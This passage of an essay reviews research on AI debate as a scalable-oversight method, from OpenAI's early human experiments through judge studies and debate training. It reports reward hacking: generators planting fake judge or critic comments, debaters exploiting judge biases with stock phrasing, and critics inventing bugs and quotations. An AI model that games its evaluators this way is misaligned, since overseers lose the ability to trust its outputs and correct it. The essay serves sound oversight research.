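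### Models that could not yet debate

OpenAI's use of people in place of models was expensive, and by the end of 2020 it no longer seemed the best way forward. Barnes and Christiano wrote that machine learning experiments or theory would probably be better suited to the next question, how far one can trust what a model has generalised from its training data.

Models were still far from ready to replace people as debaters. Irving told Filan in July 2022 that he had not yet built a system for long debates over several rounds. He said DeepMind's language models could do many things, but none particularly well. For instance, they could be polite when asked, until someone tried a little harder to trick them. People were also still needed as raters, and Irving was hiring a cognitive scientist because writing instructions that raters could follow had turned out to be a research problem.

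Weak models alone cannot explain why work slowed after 2020, since the models of 2018 were weaker still. In 2020, experiments that used people in place of models ran into trouble. It seems likely that work then slowed for a year or two because experiments with people had lost much of their appeal and experiments with models were barely possible. This is an inference from the dates, and neither Barnes nor Irving puts it that way.

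Whether models were "too weak" also depends on the kind of debate. In mid-2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that models still could not manage more than a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy collapsed, while people can debate for hours. This weakness ruled out the debates he had in mind, but not shorter debates between models, which other researchers had by then been testing for years.

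### How the OpenAI group broke up

Irving left OpenAI first, no earlier than the second half of 2019, and went on to lead the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI* (2024). Amodei's departure became public in December 2020, and he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Christiano left early in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021. She later joined Christiano's centre, where she built a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The group now operates separately as METR.

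A news item on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted on the wiki page *Paul Christiano*, reported at the time that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had left "en masse for poorly-understood reasons". In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session at the end of April 2021, Christiano wrote that he had left because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems, and OpenAI was not the best place for this. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. He was reluctant to speak for the others.

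None of this suggests that people left because debate had failed. Irving left before Barnes and Christiano published the obfuscated arguments problem, and Christiano had long expected to return to theory. The break-up separated the person most committed to using debate from the people who had learned how to run the experiments, but it doesn't explain very well why individuals stopped working on debate. Barnes stopped while still at OpenAI, and Irving carried on after leaving it.

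### Latent knowledge, RLHF and critiques

Christiano still wanted to find out what a model knows, and looked for another way to do it. The first attempt was imitative generalisation, which searches for written instructions that people can check. One difficulty, Barnes told AXRP, is that the instruction "copy the answers of this big neural network" would do extremely well on the training data. Anyone who follows it is back to trusting a system they don't understand. Doing better requires extracting the knowledge inside the network.

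In December 2021 Christiano published a report on that problem with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, who had taken part in many of OpenAI's debates. They called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond while its owners watch through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone even though the screen still shows it. The owners can train the system to answer questions by rewarding correct answers in cases they can check. But a system that tells them what they would believe from looking at the screen gives the same answers in those cases and gets the same reward.

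Irving expected a good solution to combine this approach with debate. He told Filan that the latent knowledge problem was how to get a model to report its reasons at all, while his own work assumed that it would roughly try to. A model might honestly answer simple questions about its behaviour and still be unable to explain a conclusion it had drawn from 100 terabytes of data. Debate was supposed to find the small part of such an explanation that a person most needed to see. On that view, the two approaches competed mainly for the time of a few researchers, and Christiano spent his on latent knowledge.

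RLHF attracted far more people than debate did. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it had not worked on language when Christiano and Alec Radford tried it at OpenAI in 2017. By early 2022, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang, who had been on the 2019 debate team, was the lead author of the InstructGPT paper. ChatGPT followed that November. Raters could judge most of what such models wrote reasonably well, so a method for cases that raters can't judge was less urgent. This probably drew effort away from debate, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Barnes and Irving do not give it as a reason.

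OpenAI also kept working on a small part of debate. William Saunders, who had built the web interface for the 2020 debates, was the lead author of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Saunders and colleagues trained models to write criticisms of summaries, and people who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed. The models also seemed to recognise some flaws that they did not put into words. This is similar to Barnes and Christiano's concern about knowledge that a debater can't turn into an argument.

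McAleese and colleagues took the idea further in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by using RLHF to train a model to criticise code. Raters preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring mistakes in AI-written code.

In terms of the 2018 game, Alice gives an answer, Bob makes one objection, and the judge decides without a reply from Alice. This makes the method much easier to build and gives useful results with models that could not sustain a long argument, but it also removes the protection against a bad objection. McAleese and colleagues found that their critic sometimes invented bugs, and that people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone. In a full debate, Alice would have had a reason to show that an invented bug wasn't there.

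Whether this counts as a decline of debate depends on the definition. Irving told Filan that debate in its most general sense is just models criticising themselves. He was fairly confident that this would happen, and less sure about the rest. By that definition, OpenAI never entirely stopped working on debate. But a single objection lacks the exchange of replies that the 2018 proposal depended on. The 2024 paper also came too late to have caused the slowdown, which began around 2021.

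### Irving on experiments and theory in AI companies

Irving offered a broader explanation of what AI companies work on in *Reflections on AISI*, his 2026 post about leaving the UK AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside companies tends to fall in "a fairly narrow space". According to him, companies are the best places for research that needs the strongest models or full-scale training, and people who work there easily come to think that this is the research that matters. He also blamed cultural preferences and some groupthink, and admitted that he had shared the attitude when he left DeepMind.

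Irving told 80,000 Hours that decades of machine learning have taught researchers that experiments work, and that their own successes keep confirming it. He said companies used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still hardly do any.

The disagreement goes back to OpenAI. Irving recalled that in 2018 or 2019 Amodei sketched a different approach on a blackboard, in which developers train a model on good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to generalise. Irving trusted this less because all the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise, and he expected something to change once they couldn't. His example was Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

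Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that more capable models should generalise better. Irving thought that might be true but did not want to depend on it. He also conceded that the companies might be right about experiments.

The history of debate provides a stronger argument for experiments than either of them gave. Theorists had warned that good play might be too hard to compute, but it took experiments with people to show how easily a liar could make it so. Irving himself says the problem "was found first in empirics". His best answer is that researchers can only experiment on AI models that exist, while a mathematical model can describe a debater stronger than any of them.

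Company culture doesn't explain the slowdown well, though, because the work that stopped at OpenAI was itself experimental. A preference for experiments could at most explain why companies put little effort into theoretical remedies afterwards, and even there DeepMind was an exception. Irving also had a stake in this explanation, since he was recruiting theorists for Resolution, his new research organisation.

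### What continued

At DeepMind, Irving's team built parts that a debate system would need. In one project, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to attack another. The attacker wrote something like a million questions, the target answered them, and a classifier flagged answers that looked harmful or wrong. Many false alarms were acceptable because people would check the flagged answers. The team also trained the attacker to get better at provoking failures while the target stayed fixed. Irving told Filan that this was a very primitive example of debate's self-play.

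Another project, GopherCite, dealt with the end of a debate, where the judge has to check a claim. There are few facts that every judge already knows, so the team trained a model to support its answers with exact quotations from web pages. Raters found its answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of questions and 67% on part of a harder set. A plausible, supported answer can still be false, and Irving had no good estimate of how often that happened. Filan pointed out that the model was learning to find whatever evidence sounded best for an answer it had already chosen. Irving replied that a single quotation was never meant to be enough, and that the plan was for an opponent to respond with others. Two of the GopherCite researchers, Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz, later worked on OpenAI's code critic.

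Theoretical work also resumed at DeepMind. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras wrote *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* in 2023 and presented it at a major machine learning conference the following year. But when Irving explained his move to the British government in 2024, one reason he gave was that researchers had made slow progress on many AI safety problems they had known about for years.

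Experiments with human judges moved to New York University, where Sam Bowman's group made debates between AI systems, with a person moderating, its main approach to supervising stronger models. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman credited a collaborator at Anthropic with turning the idea into a coherent plan, and traced it to the 2018 paper and the later work of Irving, Askell and Barnes. The group had started with arguments written by people. In its first experiments, published in 2022, reading these arguments did not help the judges.

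## When hearing a debate helps a judge

Bowman's group at New York University asked whether reading arguments for two answers, one right and one wrong, helps a judge choose the right one more often. This was a more basic question than the one that had stopped the work at OpenAI. In experiments of this kind, researchers only measure how often the judge is right and don't use the verdicts to train a model.

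### Arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They hired fourteen writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge believed them. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story, the quotations and the arguments before choosing between two answers. For comparison, the judges answered other questions with only the story and the quotations, or with only the story.

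Quotations helped judges but arguments did not, and judges were most accurate when they saw quotations without arguments. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. The writers had also worked separately, so they did not respond to each other's arguments, and the researchers thought debate might need such responses to work.

Letting debaters reply to each other did not detectably help judges either. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added written counter-arguments, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. This difference could be due to chance.

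In both experiments the judges could search the story themselves. Reading arguments took time they could have spent on the evidence, which may be part of why the arguments didn't help.

### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the stories but no longer let the judge read them. In this hidden-text setting, the judge sees only what the debaters write and the passages they quote. Nineteen people, twelve of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

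Judges reported how likely they thought each answer was, and their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Certainty scores 0 if the judge is right and is ruinous if the judge is wrong, so it pays to report honest probabilities.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. They were right in 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a consultant argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. A judge who said 50% at the start would have scored better than the consultancy average.

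The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the mix of debaters changed over those months.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 kept reusing the same quotations, and it was bad at lying. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human consultant did the same. Michael and colleagues inferred that as models get better at arguing, debate should become more reliable and consultancy less so.

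*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction. The team, mainly from University College London, Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, used the same kind of question and again hid the story from the judge. The main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the version most likely to convince a judge.

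Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so the debates made up for much, but not all, of the disadvantage of not reading it.

Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different strengths. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's worry that a search for persuasive arguments will mostly find the judge's weaknesses. But picking the best of sixteen drafts is a very weak search compared with the one he had in mind, and the models had already gone through RLHF, which may have made them less likely to lie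 or worse at it.

Software checked each quotation against the story and told the judge whether it was genuine. AI judges did worse without quotations, since a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. But they did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, a pattern Parrish and colleagues had already seen in people. This suggests that much of the benefit in the hidden-text setting comes from having two readers look for evidence, and that the arguments may do some harm.

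### When the judge sees everything

Hiding a story from the judge, like hiding the pixels in 2018, gives the debaters more information but doesn't make them better at reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore extended the test to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They hid an article from the judge in three tasks and nothing in the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, three of them weaker than the debater.

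Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. The results were less encouraging when the researchers compared debate with a judge answering the question alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone, but every judge did best when it could read the article.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

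- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone than with a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse than it did alone.

The second and third cases are closest to the intended use, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but not hopelessly so. These cases show a small benefit at best. Stronger debaters also improved the judge's accuracy less than they had in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

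Kenton and colleagues remained fairly optimistic about debate. They suspected that models get little training in judging debates, because developers tune them mainly to answer questions, and that more training might help. Their experiments could not show whether this was true.

### A consultant who has to lie

In all these comparisons, the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues gave two reasons for this. The judge starts with even odds, as in a debate between a right and a wrong answer. This setup also imitates the worst case of RLHF, a model that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. They acknowledged that a real model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time.

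Whether researchers assign the consultant's answer or let it choose greatly affects how debate compares with consultancy. A judge who believes everything the consultant says is right 50% of the time if the researchers assign the answers, but is as accurate as the consultant if the consultant chooses. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of Kenton and colleagues' text questions with nothing hidden. Some of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from forcing the consultant to lie, and Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline.

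A later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with scientific sources to cite. In 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% beforehand to 70.1% afterward. In 448 consultancies, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Their breakdown of the consultancies implies that judges ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the truth, but in only 37% of those where it defended a falsehood. If the same rates applied to a consultant that is right a fraction p of the time, the judge's accuracy would be

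0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

This exceeds the 70% accuracy that judges reached with debate once p is above about 0.7. Judges did ten points better with debate than with a consultant who was wrong half the time, but on these figures they would do no better with debate than with a consultant who was wrong three times in ten. The true break-even value of p is probably somewhat higher, because questions that a consultant gets wrong on its own tend to be hard for the judge too.

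In March 2024 Fabien Roger proposed a fairer comparison called open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues tested it alongside a version of debate in which one debater chooses its answer and the other opposes it. When an article was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate with the open consultant than in the debates. But they believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In the debates, they trusted a debater who had chosen the right answer a little less, but were much better at noticing when it had chosen the wrong one.

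Which result matters more depends on the purpose. Listening to a model that is usually right may be enough for someone who only wants good answers. But someone using the verdicts to train a model should care more about its mistakes, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. The forced consultant is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a model that is trying to mislead its supervisor, but a poor one for the models people use today.

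Debate also lets the judge hear both sides, while a single consultant argues for only one. *Double consultancy* separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the debaters responding to each other. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither writer has seen the other's case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were right on 82.5% of the easier questions with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On the harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's lead over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, although the debaters' responses to each other may have helped on the harder questions.

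### When the critic knows better

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate mainly with open consultancy and hid nothing from the judge. In both, one model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as critic and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, so the researchers could check every verdict.

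They measured the judge by its macro-F1 score. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions that the judge recognises. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "incorrect" verdicts. If 80% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of about 44%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution. Accuracy alone would have hidden this failing, which is common in consultancy.

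Debate improved the score for three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain over open consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
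| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The size of the gain depends partly on how the prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by whether the judge has what they call a usable advantage. This requires the critic to be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to treat the critic's objection as something to check. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken and tended to summarise what each side had said.

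In all five pairs, models were better at checking solutions than at finding them, but two pairs gained nothing from debate, so this advantage alone was not enough for debate to help the judge.

Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. A critic could name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through it. Judges accepted wrong solutions seven to ten percentage points less often, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not produce the same benefit, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain it.

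Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, and the other two met neither part of the condition, so the experiment can't show which part matters more.

In the pairs that gained, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. The judge had more or less adopted the opinion of a better-informed model, which was free to agree with the proposer and had never been trained to win debates. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge might be less reliable, and this experiment doesn't test how a judge would handle one.

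### Replies that add nothing

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's first objection. In the pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict as with the rebuttals 94–99% of the time, so the first objection provided nearly all of the benefit.

Earlier experiments with AI debaters had produced similar results. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became markedly less accurate after the second. The researchers used three rounds anyway, because a debater needs that many to make a case, attack the opponent's case and respond to the opponent's attack. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant difference.

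This is awkward for the 2018 proposal, which relied on the replies to narrow a dispute to something the judge could settle.

One explanation for why rebuttals add nothing is that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, a weakness Irving described to 80,000 Hours. If he is right, the debaters are already running out of useful things to say when the rebuttals begin. He expected a superintelligent model not to have this problem, and concluded that present experiments are not yet in the right regime.

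The tasks may also be to blame. If a critic finds an input that breaks a program, even good debaters have nothing left to discuss. The answer to a multiple-choice question about a short story often depends on one or two passages. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need questions that one objection can't settle and models that can sustain a long argument about them.

In the human debates at New York University, a quarter of the judges' mistakes came in debates that the judge had ended after the first round, before either side could answer the other. This is weak evidence that replies are useful when the debaters are good at making them, because Michael and colleagues examined only the mistakes and did not report how often judges who stopped that early were right.

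So far, the experiments with AI debaters mainly support the simpler arrangement of a single answer and a single objection, which is close to what OpenAI built with its code critic. They provide little evidence on whether a long debate would protect a judge from a dishonest objection.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

People supervising AI systems will often have opinions about the answers beforehand, unlike the readers of obscure science fiction stories. Rahman and colleagues therefore chose COVID-19 as their topic and recruited equal numbers of judges with mainstream and sceptical views.

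Debate raised the accuracy of both sceptics and people with mainstream views by about seven percentage points. Consultancy raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered the mainstream group's from 63.4% to 56.0%. The main danger for the mainstream group was being talked out of a correct answer, which happened in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant.

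In this study, AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions and 70.1% for human judges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a different result that October in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The judges chose which statement in a pair was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

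After debate, the share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Accuracy after debate was still low for a choice between two statements. It matches 53 correct answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultant group, so it had more mistakes to correct.

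Most AI judges did not improve significantly. Without any instruction about what to believe, they changed as follows:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. When the researchers told the models to start from a true or false belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, by seven and ten points. The paper's title is therefore slightly too broad.

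Before reading anything, most of these models were right far more often than people were after a debate, so the results don't show that people are better judges. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debaters could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. This fits the large gains that Khan and colleagues found with AI judges that could not have known the story.

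### Juries

Irving and the UK AI Security Institute had suggested using several judges instead of one. Carro and colleagues tried this with both people and models.

The simplest jury is a majority vote. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes and each is right with probability q. The majority is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability q, the majority is right about 61% of the time at q = 0.576, the accuracy of a single person after a debate. At q = 0.4, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. A debate that raises the average judge's accuracy from below one half to above it should therefore help a jury more than an individual.

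The results with people roughly fit this. The researchers later combined individual verdicts into group votes, and the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in any condition. Discussion did not help in another experiment, where accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% after people talked about the debate for a few minutes.

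AI juries gained less from debate. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and had them vote in groups of three, but the debates did not significantly improve the result. Requiring the copies to discuss the question until they agreed reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the jury from three copies to seven did not help either, as one would expect if copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

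Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries from 58.3% to 64.3% when the juries mixed several models. Minority members in these juries gave in 27.8% of the time when they were wrong and 11.1% of the time when they were right, so discussion moved the minority towards the truth. In juries made up of seven copies of one model, minority members gave in only 8.6% of the time when they were wrong and 16.5% of the time when they were right. The mixed juries also had members with different invented backgrounds, so it isn't certain that the variety of models made the difference.

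### The conditions under which debate helps

Debate most clearly helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks and can present it in a form the judge can check, such as a verified quotation or an input that breaks a program. It is less clear that debate helps when the judge has to weigh the arguments themselves. In the physics debates at OpenAI, the judge had no such evidence and had to follow a long chain of reasoning. None of these later experiments reproduced that situation, so their successes don't show that debaters can no longer use obfuscated arguments.

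The judge also has to be weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. A judge as strong as the debaters has little to gain, and one as weak as Gemma 7B can't make use of the debate. This limit on the gap is a problem for a method meant to supervise systems far more capable than their supervisors. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but oversight in all four games was less likely to succeed as the overseen model grew stronger.

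Debate is most useful when the judge would otherwise rely on an adviser that is often wrong or trying to mislead. If the adviser is usually right, listening to it alone can work as well on average, though the judge will miss more of its mistakes.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing two things before relying on debate: whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. The first test requires questions with known answers. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, so a developer would have to run the test on easier questions and hope the result holds for harder ones.

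## What happens when models are trained to debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but tests with untrained debaters only show how reliable the judge is before training. By the end of training, the debaters will have had long practice at finding what persuades the judge. If a judge is right 90% of the time, its mistakes may share a cause, such as a tendency to trust confident language. A debater that learns to exploit this tendency can do so in every debate, and the judge's accuracy will then fall well below 90%.

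### Early attempts

Ansh Radhakrishnan trained models to debate at Anthropic and described the results in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Debaters based on Claude 2 read a story that the judge could not see, and each wrote one argument for an assigned answer. They never saw each other's arguments, because in Anthropic's earlier attempts models had failed to engage with their opponents. A debater received a higher reward the more strongly the judge preferred its answer.

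In the first runs, the debaters learned to open their arguments for a wrong answer by saying that the right one might seem correct at first glance, but that a closer look supported theirs. The judge favoured this formula. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the true answers, and the problem went away.

Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%. But each figure is an average over weak and strong debaters, so the rise reflects the judge's training. Radhakrishnan found no clear link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy.

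Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found such a link a year later at New York University, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They also used hidden stories, but kept the judge fixed while they trained the debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate from both and recorded how confident the judge ended up in the model's side. If these confidences were r₁ and r₂, they trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

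1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

For example, if one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the model should prefer the first about 80% of the time.

The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the debater at the start of this training. A consultant trained the same way became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. The debater had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters that did best with the judge used in training also did best with another model as judge, but this was much less true of the consultants, which had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

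In both experiments, the researchers told the debaters which answer to defend. The models could therefore learn to argue better, but they couldn't learn to give better answers, which is the purpose of debate training.

### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that purpose directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. Their debates ran as follows:

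1. The generator receives a mathematics problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a critique of it.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

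If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Both can also lose reward for breaking length or format rules.

A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems, which resembled those in a difficult American school competition. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

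For comparison, the researchers trained the same model by ordinary RLAIF, with the same judge but no critic. They also trained it on the true answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect reward. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

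The share of the gap that debate recovered was

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is uncertain because the researchers trained on the true answers only once. If the real ceiling were 75.9%, the bottom of their 95% interval, the same gain would be about 65% of the gap. They estimated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledged that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

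The difference after the peak matters more than the two extra points. With RLAIF, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that can safely run for too long is much more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

### How the judge held up

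Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Like macro-F1, this measure is low for a judge that accepts almost everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. It is right 78% of the time, and its coefficient is 0.44. Then suppose the generator learns to make almost anything look convincing, so the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 28 wrong ones. The judge is still right 71% of the time, but its coefficient drops to 0.14.

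With RLAIF, the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The generator had learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. It did this about 90% of the time before training was a third complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, the coefficient stayed stable much longer. The generator still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks. Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the generator learned to fool it even faster. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and performance then fell quickly.

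Kenton and colleagues checked whether training was cycling, a concern raised in the 2018 paper, by playing generators and critics from different stages of training against each other. Both improved early and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

### Weaker judges and an extra reply

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems itself. The generator learned to fool this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy was nearly as high as it was for the standard judge without a reply.

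The reply had made no difference with the standard judge in preliminary runs, and tests with untrained debaters had mostly found no benefit from replies. This is some evidence that longer debates can help when the judge can't evaluate a solution alone. But the debaters didn't argue well. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the generator answered with accusations and words in capital letters.

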